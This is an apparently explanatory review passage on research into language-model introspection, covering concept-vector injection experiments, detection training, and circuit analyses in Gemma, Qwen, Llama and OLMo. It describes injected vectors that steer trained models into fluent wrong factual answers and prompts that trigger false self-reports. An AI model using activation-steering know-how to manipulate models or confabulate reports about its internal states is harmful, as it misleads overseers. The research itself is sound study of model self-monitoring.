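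*Counterfactual Self Reports Not Well Posed* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model's self-report is grounded. The report should change when the experimenter changes the intervention and keeps the prompt fixed. If the intervention stays fixed, small changes to the examples in the prompt should not make the model report on a different source. In the paper's experiments, such changes did change the source reported, though less when the prompt explicitly tied the report to one mechanism. The obsessive prompt causes a similar failure, since it changes what Llama says about injections even when nothing has been injected.

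One response is to train the model. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to say whether a concept vector was present and to name the concept. They used 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing, and injected each vector about two thirds of the way through the network, only at the last token of the prompt. Three quarters of the detection training examples contained a concept vector, and in a third of those the prompt suggested a different concept. The remaining quarter had either random noise or no injection.

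| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No model raised a false alarm on trials without an injection. Naming 70% of concepts that never appeared in training, from a vector at a single token, is far beyond what untrained models have managed. But the figures depend on the setup. Llama 3 8B detected 88% of injections in a comparison of injection depths, but only 43.3% at the same depth in the main experiment. Gemma 2 9B claimed an injection on every trial without one when it was trained and tested with injections a quarter of the way through the network.

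The training also cut Gemma's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level mathematics problems, from 82.8% to 13.0%. Weakening the fine-tuning by a tenth raised the score to 33.2% without reducing detection. Most of the controls described below were run on Gemma after it had lost much of its general ability.

### A detector for concept vectors

Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the trained model is not a generic anomaly detector. They base this on trials with random noise of the same magnitude as a concept vector, in which Gemma denied an injection 94% of the time. They also made vectors for the same concepts by other methods and measured their cosine similarity to the training vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

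| Source of the vector | Cosine similarity to training vector | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages (as in training) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression probe | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

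All the vectors had the same length, so the length rule can't produce this pattern, and Gemma responds to direction. But the table has no vector with a similarity between 0.29 and 0.70, so it doesn't show whether detection fades gradually or stops at some threshold.

But the indifference to noise is largely something that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained into the model. One training example in eight contained random noise, and they count a denial as the correct answer to it. Their own theory would otherwise suggest the reverse. They estimate how easily an ideal detector could find a known vector v as

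SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where α is the injection strength and Σ describes how much the activations normally vary in each direction. A vector is easier to find where there is little natural variation. If the standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a vector of length 2 scores 1 in the first and 20 in the second. Concept vectors lie in directions in which prompts naturally differ, whereas a random vector lies mostly in quiet ones. A detector built to notice any tampering should therefore find random noise especially easy.

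The trained model's answer to noise is also wrong when judged by Lindsey's question, because somebody did alter its activations and it says that nobody did. The model has learned to report the presence of a vector of the kind used in training. Singh and colleagues expected that training could probably teach a model to tell injections from prompts, but they don't think this would be evidence about whether models acquire the ability by themselves.

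The mechanism in Gemma is consistent with a learned readout. As an injected vector passes through the later layers, its effect on the residual stream turns towards a direction that all the concepts share. The similarity to that direction rises from about 0.2 at layer 28, the injection layer, to about 0.75 at layer 41. The untrained model transforms the vectors in a similarly regular way, but the resulting direction doesn't make the trained model report anything. Fine-tuning seems to have redirected an existing process and linked it to a verbal report.

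Being able to report an injected vector doesn't help a model resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that pushed five of the models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. After detection training, all five gave the intended wrong answer more often, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. This is partly because untrained models often produced gibberish under strong injections, while the trained ones gave fluent wrong answers.

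### The missing trial

In two further controls, the text mentioned a different concept from the injected one. A commenter on *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* had suggested naming a different concept in the question, arguing that this should push a confabulating model towards "no". Sridharan's mismatch test did this with untrained models, whose answers did not depend on which concept he had injected. The trained Gemma did much better, naming the injected concept on 89% of such trials. When earlier text primed it with a different concept, it was correct on 70%. It never named the wrong concept on the primed trials, so the text seems to have made it miss the injection rather than report the primed concept.

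All of these trials include an injection. The controls omit the trial that is decisive for Singh and colleagues, which has suggestive text and no injection. That trial would be hard for this detector. Its training vectors come from prompts like Lindsey's, such as "Tell me about sushi", so an ordinary request can move the model about as far along one of these vectors as an injection of strength 1.

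Gemma detected almost nothing below strength 1 and more than 90% of injections at strength 2. It may therefore respond only when a concept is more prominent than ordinary text would make it, which would be a sensible way to distinguish an injection from a mention. An instruction to think about nothing but sushi might push the activations past the same threshold. If the trained model did not report an injection in that case, it would have passed the test that Llama 3.1 70B failed.

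## Gemma 3 27B: tracing how the model comes to say yes

Singh and colleagues want evidence about what happens inside a model, which it cannot provide through its answers alone. Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues looked for such evidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Their paper, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026), proposes a circuit, a chain of components that leads from the injected vector to the word "yes". Lindsey is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent check on his interpretation, but the model and code are public, so anyone can repeat the measurements.

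### Garlic always, silk never

Macar and colleagues used Lindsey's method to make vectors for his 50 words and 450 others. They injected each vector at layer 37 of 62 with strength 4, the setting at which Gemma most often both detected an injection and named the concept. They ran 100 trials for each concept, so choosing the best setting can hardly have inflated the results by chance. Gemma claimed to detect an injection on 38.2% of injection trials and on none of the control trials.

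Detection rates for individual concepts varied widely around the average. Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts on at least 90% of trials and never detected 63 of them. It detected "garlic" every time and "chocolate" 99 times in 100, but never detected "silk", "mirrors" or "irony". Uncertainty alone would push the rate of yes answers no higher than 50%, so it can't be the whole explanation for the 55 best-detected concepts.

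*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) supports the basic result with a different test, which asks models that accept images whether they saw a concept or had it injected. The researchers used 50 concepts to choose the settings, again selecting layer 37 for Gemma, and then tested 150. Gemma detected and named the concept, without claiming to see it, on 34.7% of injection trials. It reported an injection on three of the 972 trials without one.

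The absence of false positives is more fragile than it looks. Lindsey's question begins with a trial number, and Macar and colleagues measured false positives with the numbers 1 to 10. Some other numbers cause false alarms. "Trial 30" reliably makes Gemma report a thought about apples when nobody has injected anything. (Apples were also Qwen3-235B's favourite wrong guess.)

### Removing the reason to mention a concept

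Macar and colleagues tried seven wordings of the prompt on Gemma and Qwen3-235B. Some removed any incentive to bring up the injected concept, for example by offering the model another way to discuss any concept it liked, or by penalising it for mentioning one. Both models still detected a moderate share of injections, with no false positives. Two prompts that told the model less about the experiment led to more false positives and lower detection rates.

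The penalty is a harder test than Lindsey's invitation to choose another topic because it discourages saying "yes" only as a way to bring up bread. A tendency to mention the concept therefore seems unlikely to be the main explanation for the "yes" answers.

These results don't address a bias caused by the injection, which is a serious problem for Qwen at the layer they used. There is a little more evidence about this bias for Gemma. *Did I See It or Think It?* found that injections did not make "yes" more common on false factual questions. The model said "yes" at most 8% of the time, compared with 5–10% without an injection or with a random vector. If every question started at 5%, a push of 3 logits toward "yes" would have raised the rate to about 50%. But the 5% could also come from a few questions that the model always gets wrong while it answers the others with a firm "no", and then the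 same push might barely change the rate.

### Is there a single "yes" direction?

The simplest yes-bias account is that some concept vectors happen to point partly in a direction that makes the model say "yes". The vector for "garlic" would have a large component in this direction, and the vector for "silk" a very small one.

Macar and colleagues split the concepts into well-detected and poorly detected groups at a detection rate of 32%, then subtracted the second group's average vector from the first's. This gives the most obvious direction in which the groups differ. Any concept vector is the sum of a component along this direction and a remainder. If only the direction mattered, giving a well-detected concept the component of a poorly detected one should lower its detection rate to about 9%, the typical rate for the second group, while swapping the remainder should have no effect.

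Swapping the component lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, and swapping the remainder lowered it to 44.4%, so detection depends on both the direction and the rest of the vector.

This result could also arise if there is a single "yes" direction that differs somewhat from the one the researchers calculated, because both parts of the vector would then contain some of it. They repeated the swap with the direction that best predicted detection in a regression, and there the remainder mattered more. But a regression on 500 vectors with 5,376 entries each might also miss the true direction.

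A second experiment closes the loophole because it tests the linear account whatever the direction is. The researchers took pairs of concepts and injected the direction leading from one to the other, then the same direction reversed. If "yes" starts 5 logits below "no" and the first injection adds 8, the model says "yes" about 95% of the time. Under a purely linear account, the reversed injection must subtract 8, leaving "yes" 13 logits behind, so at most one of the two injections can trigger a report.

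Both did in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of poorly detected concepts. So a single linear "yes" direction can't fully explain the results, although one may contribute. This agrees with Lindsey's finding that negated vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones on Claude.

Two other simple explanations fit the results poorly. The length of a concept vector correlates only weakly with detection, and the correlation is negative (−0.15), so Gemma does not seem to follow the kind of length rule described earlier. Gemma also does not mainly detect the vectors that most directly raise the logit of their own word. That property correlates with detection at 0.37, compared with 0.61 for the component along the calculated direction, and turning poorly detected vectors towards the directions that produce words did not make Gemma detect them more often.

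When the researchers injected the calculated direction during ordinary conversation, Gemma became more assertive and enthusiastic and less cautious. They suggest that concepts with more of this direction create a sharper anomaly. But a vector that makes a model bolder could also make it more willing to claim that it detects a thought. The tests don't rule this out, and the swap experiment shows that this component accounts for a good part of the difference between concepts. The tests also don't rule out a bias that works in both directions, such as one caused by any large disturbance.

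### How an injection switches off "no"

Each layer of the network has an attention part and an MLP, which processes the vector of one token at a time. Macar and colleagues reset the MLPs one by one to their normal output while leaving the injection in place. Resetting the MLP in layer 45 reduced detection the most. This MLP was also the only one whose output significantly raised detection when they copied it from an injection trial into a trial without an injection.

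To look inside the MLPs, they used transcoders. These are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP and break its computation into many features, most of which are inactive at any moment. The proposed circuit has two kinds of features.

Gate features promote "no". The most important one, in layer 45, is most active without an injection, and its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the vector is added or subtracted. In ordinary text, it activates just before an emphatic "no", as in "oh no" or "can't say no".

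Evidence carriers are earlier features whose activity rises with the injection and suppresses the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them. Some relate to the injected concept, such as geology features when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and changes of topic.

A single gate could not work without something like the carriers. A feature normally responds more and more strongly in one direction, so it cannot by itself peak in the middle. Two carriers can produce the peak. If s is the amount of bread vector added, let one carrier equal s when s is positive and the other equal −s when s is negative, with both otherwise at zero. A gate that starts at 5 and loses whatever the carriers contribute then has the value

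gate = max(0, 5 − |s|)

It is 5 without an injection, 2 when s is 3 or −3, and 0 when s is at least 5 or at most −5. With enough carriers for different directions, the gate would respond to many kinds of disturbance.

The table shows how interventions on each step affected detection. "Reset" means returning components to their normal values during an injection trial, and "copy" means putting their values from an injection trial into a trial without an injection.

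| Intervention | Detection before → after |
|---|---|
| Reset the MLP in layer 45 | 39.0% → 24.2% |
| Reset the top gates (up to 200) | 39.5% → 10.1% |
| Copy the top gates | 0% → 25.1% at most |
| Reset 441,000 evidence carriers | 38.6% → 13.8% |
| Copy the evidence carriers | 0% → about 10.5% |
| Reset the 200 features that most promote "yes" | No meaningful change |

The evidence for the gates is good. Fewer than 200 features account for most of the detection rate, and the features that promote "yes" don't seem to matter. Gemma answers "yes" mainly because the injection removes the support for "no".

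The evidence for the carriers is weaker. The researchers selected these features partly because their output opposes the gates, so it is not very surprising that resetting them roughly doubled the main gate's activity. Resetting 441,000 features also comes fairly close to undoing the injection. And the main gate's activity predicts poorly which concepts Gemma detects, with a correlation of −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation.

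Critics can find some support in the gates, which look like general features for "no". Copying the gates' values makes Gemma report a thought on up to a quarter of trials with no injected thought. If injection suppresses the gates regardless of the question, the circuit produces a yes-bias. A direct test would measure the same gates during injection while Gemma answers an unrelated question to which it would otherwise say "no" about as firmly. The factual questions in *Did I See It or Think It?* suggest that any general effect is limited, but "no" answers to such questions may have support that doesn't depend on these gates.

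### Naming the concept

Gemma detects injected concepts best when the injection is in the middle layers. But forced identification, in which researchers write the claim of detection for the model and it names the concept, keeps improving as the injection moves to later layers, as one would expect if the vector itself supplies the word.

Resetting the gates removed three quarters of the detection but lowered forced identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Gemma could still name many concepts whose injection it would no longer have reported. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's argument that larger models can detect an injection without identifying its content. *Did I See It or Think It?* gives an even more extreme example, in which Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections but named the concept only 3.3% of the time. It reported 9% of random injections and none when nothing was injected.

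Detection and identification aren't completely separate in Gemma. Resetting the evidence carriers lowered forced identification to 38.3%, so some of them probably contribute to both. Gemma was also better at naming the concepts it detected often. When it claimed to detect a concept, it named the right one 66.1% of the time for the best-detected concepts and 46.9% of the time for poorly detected ones.

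### Post-training and the default "no"

The base version of Gemma reported detecting a thought on 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart. The released model answered "yes" on injection trials about as often (38.2%), but had learned to answer "no" on control trials. The main gate also responded much more weakly to injection in the base model.

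Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training develops the circuit. The similar percentages could also mean that post-training teaches the model to say "no" by default, and that a strong injection breaks this default, so the model goes back to guessing. That would not easily explain detection rates above 90% for some concepts, unless the base model also says "yes" to those concepts far more often than to others. Comparing the two models concept by concept would help to decide between these explanations.

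The published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B show that preference training is the stage that matters. In the paper's table, the detection rate minus the false positive rate was −11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on sample dialogues and +9.8 after preference training.

A pull towards uncertainty could produce that reversal if OLMo said "yes" on most control trials before preference training. Injection would then make "yes" less common before that training and more common afterwards, once the default had changed to "no". Incoherent answers also count as failures, which may have helped push the first figure below zero. OLMo's gain is therefore weaker evidence of detection than Gemma's 38 points.

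The researchers ran their own preference training on the fine-tuned OLMo, using 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The difference rose to +14.4 points. Training on only the better answers gave −13.5, and randomizing which answer was marked as better gave almost zero, so the model has to learn from the comparison. The subject of the pairs hardly matters, since pairs in many languages produced +14.9 on their own and even mathematics pairs produced +7.8. None of this training was about introspection, and the researchers do not know why it has this effect.

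Preference training is not enough on its own, however, since the same method gained only +4.6 points at most when applied to the base version of Gemma. It also isn't necessary for every test of this kind, because base models can already locate a disturbed sentence. It seems to make the model reliably answer "no" when nothing has been injected.

This tendency to say "no" can also be too strong. Macar and colleagues found that weakening a model's refusal behaviour raises detection. They also trained five models to prefer answers saying that the model has some functional counterpart to feelings or thoughts over answers denying it. At a moderate injection strength, detection improved in all five, with false positives close to zero. Training the models to sound emotional produced many false positives, and training them to hedge had no effect. Apparently, the models had learned to deny having internal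 states, and this hid some of what they could detect.

### Self-monitoring or an anomaly detector?

Lindsey suggested in 2025 that an anomaly detector might be enough to explain Claude's answers, and the circuit in Gemma may be such a detector. Macar and colleagues also describe the circuit as anomaly detection. They say it grounds the model's answers in its internal states in a nontrivial way, and that the difference between real and simulated introspection is hard even to define.

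A correct "yes" from this circuit could meet Lindsey's criteria of accuracy, grounding and internality, but it less clearly meets his fourth, metacognitive representation. A feature for geology responds to a granite vector much as it would to a page about granite, and a feature for "no" then becomes less active. Neither feature obviously represents a thought about granite as the model's own.

A defender can reply that the representation may be spread over many features, and that the whole pattern reflects a mismatch between the activations and the conversation. The gates might do this, but the interventions show only that they respond to a disturbance, which a mechanism with no access to the conversation could also do. The misleading prompt about sushi would be a good way to separate these possibilities. If an obsession written into the text suppressed the gates as much as an injected one,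 the gates would not be comparing the activations with what the text warrants.

Another experiment shows that Gemma's default answers greatly understate its ability to detect injections, but also that this ability is narrow. The researchers trained a single vector on 400 concepts so that Gemma would report an injection when there was one and deny it otherwise. They added the vector to one layer on every trial, with or without an injection. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by 74.7 points, still without false positives.

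The vector is the same on every trial, so it carries no information about whether there is an injection. It can only change how the model uses information it already has. Suppose "yes" is 2 logits behind "no" on injection trials and 12 behind on control trials. Adding 6 logits to "yes" on every trial raises its probability from 12% to 98% on injection trials, but only to about 0.2% on control trials. The 10-logit difference between the two kinds of trial must have existed before the vector was added, whether it comes from detection or bias.

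If the vector had strengthened a general ability to monitor itself, Gemma should have improved at related tasks. It did not:

| Task | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that someone else wrote an answer in its name | 36.3% | 16.1% |
| Mentions a hint that changed its answer, on general knowledge questions | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| Spots made-up statements in dialogues | 73.9% | 74.7% |

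The researchers think the drops occurred because the training answers were short and confident, and the vector made Gemma's answers short and confident too. That is plausible, so the drops don't prove that detection interferes with other kinds of self-knowledge. But there is no sign of a shared ability either, which fits Lindsey's suspicion that Claude uses separate mechanisms for detecting injections and for recognising its own words.

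### Separate attention heads for "whether" and "where"

A circuit made of transcoder features may not match the model's computation exactly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, published in September 2026 by Jiahong Zou, Xiangkun Sun and colleagues, avoids this problem by working with attention heads. Each head in an attention layer matches its own query from the current token against the stored keys.

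Researchers injected a concept into one of ten words in a list and asked Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B which word had changed, with "none" as an eleventh option. In each model, they found 32 attention heads in the middle layers that affect whether the model picks a word or answers "none". Copying these heads' outputs from an injection trial into a clean one made the model pick a word more often, and copying them from a clean trial into an injection trial made it answer "none" more often. One or two heads in a later layer affect which word it picks.

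In the best experiment, Zou and colleagues manipulated both groups in a clean trial. They gave the first group the outputs it had produced when the injection was at one position, say word 3, and the second group the outputs it had produced when the injection was at another, say word 7. The models named the second group's position on 38–40% of trials and the first group's on only 3–5%. When they reset the first group to normal, the models tended to answer "none" even when the second group still carried a location.

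They argue that this satisfies Lindsey's fourth criterion, at least in a functional sense, because something else regulates whether the model reports a position, so the disturbance isn't translated directly into one. But any question with the option "none" requires a model to decide whether to give a position as well as which one. To show that the first group has anything to do with introspection, one would have to check that it doesn't play the same part when the model is asked, for example, which word names an animal.

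Detection is not very reliable in this setup either. With number labels in shuffled order, Llama named a position on 26 of 30 trials without an injection. The injections were also extreme. In Llama and Gemma, they were made at the first layer, with vectors five or six times as long as the activations they altered. The circuit may therefore have little to do with what happens in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma after an injection at a much later layer.

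The vector's position may explain why Macar and colleagues found no important individual attention heads. In Lindsey's test, the vector also acts on the last token before the answer, where the MLPs can respond to it without relying on attention.

The studies do agree that the size of a disturbance matters less than how the model processes it. In Qwen3-4B, well-located concepts changed the keys read by the first group of heads 1.2 times as much as poorly located ones did, and the heads' queries responded to that change 1.8 times as strongly. Neither result looks like the work of a detector that only measures how far the activations have moved.

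### When a choice and a report share a cause

An injected vector gives a model a state unrelated to what it is doing. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson and colleagues study a model's reports about preferences it actually uses. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One character might choose washing machines by their noise and price, according to weights that the training data never stated. In a separate conversation, they asked the model for those weights.

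After 1,000 training steps, the model chose well but described its choices badly. The correlation between the weights it stated and the weights that fitted its choices was 0.25. By step 3,000 it was 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. By then, the information about preferences had also moved five or six layers earlier in the network. In a smaller Qwen model, restricting training to early layers also made the reports more accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that preferences must be available early enough for the layers that produce verbal reports to use them.

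They then trained 32 new pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and estimated how much every trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns of contribution, the average similarity between the two tasks was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that the accurate reports and the choices had a common cause, as grounding requires.

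The measure is much less useful for judging a single model, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap. If the scores were normally distributed, an accurate reporter would score higher than an inaccurate one in about 82% of random pairs. The comparison is also confounded, because the researchers built all the accurate models on the step-3,000 version and all the inaccurate ones on the step-1,000 version. Other differences between those versions could have contributed to the gap.

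Singh and colleagues test whether a model's reports can break down while its behaviour stays intact. Atkinson and colleagues instead look for components shared by the report and the behaviour, as evidence that both come from the same source. A model could pass both tests if it stored a preference in one place and used separate components to read it out. It could also pass the shared-components test without observing itself, if the stored preference directly influenced both the choice and the description.
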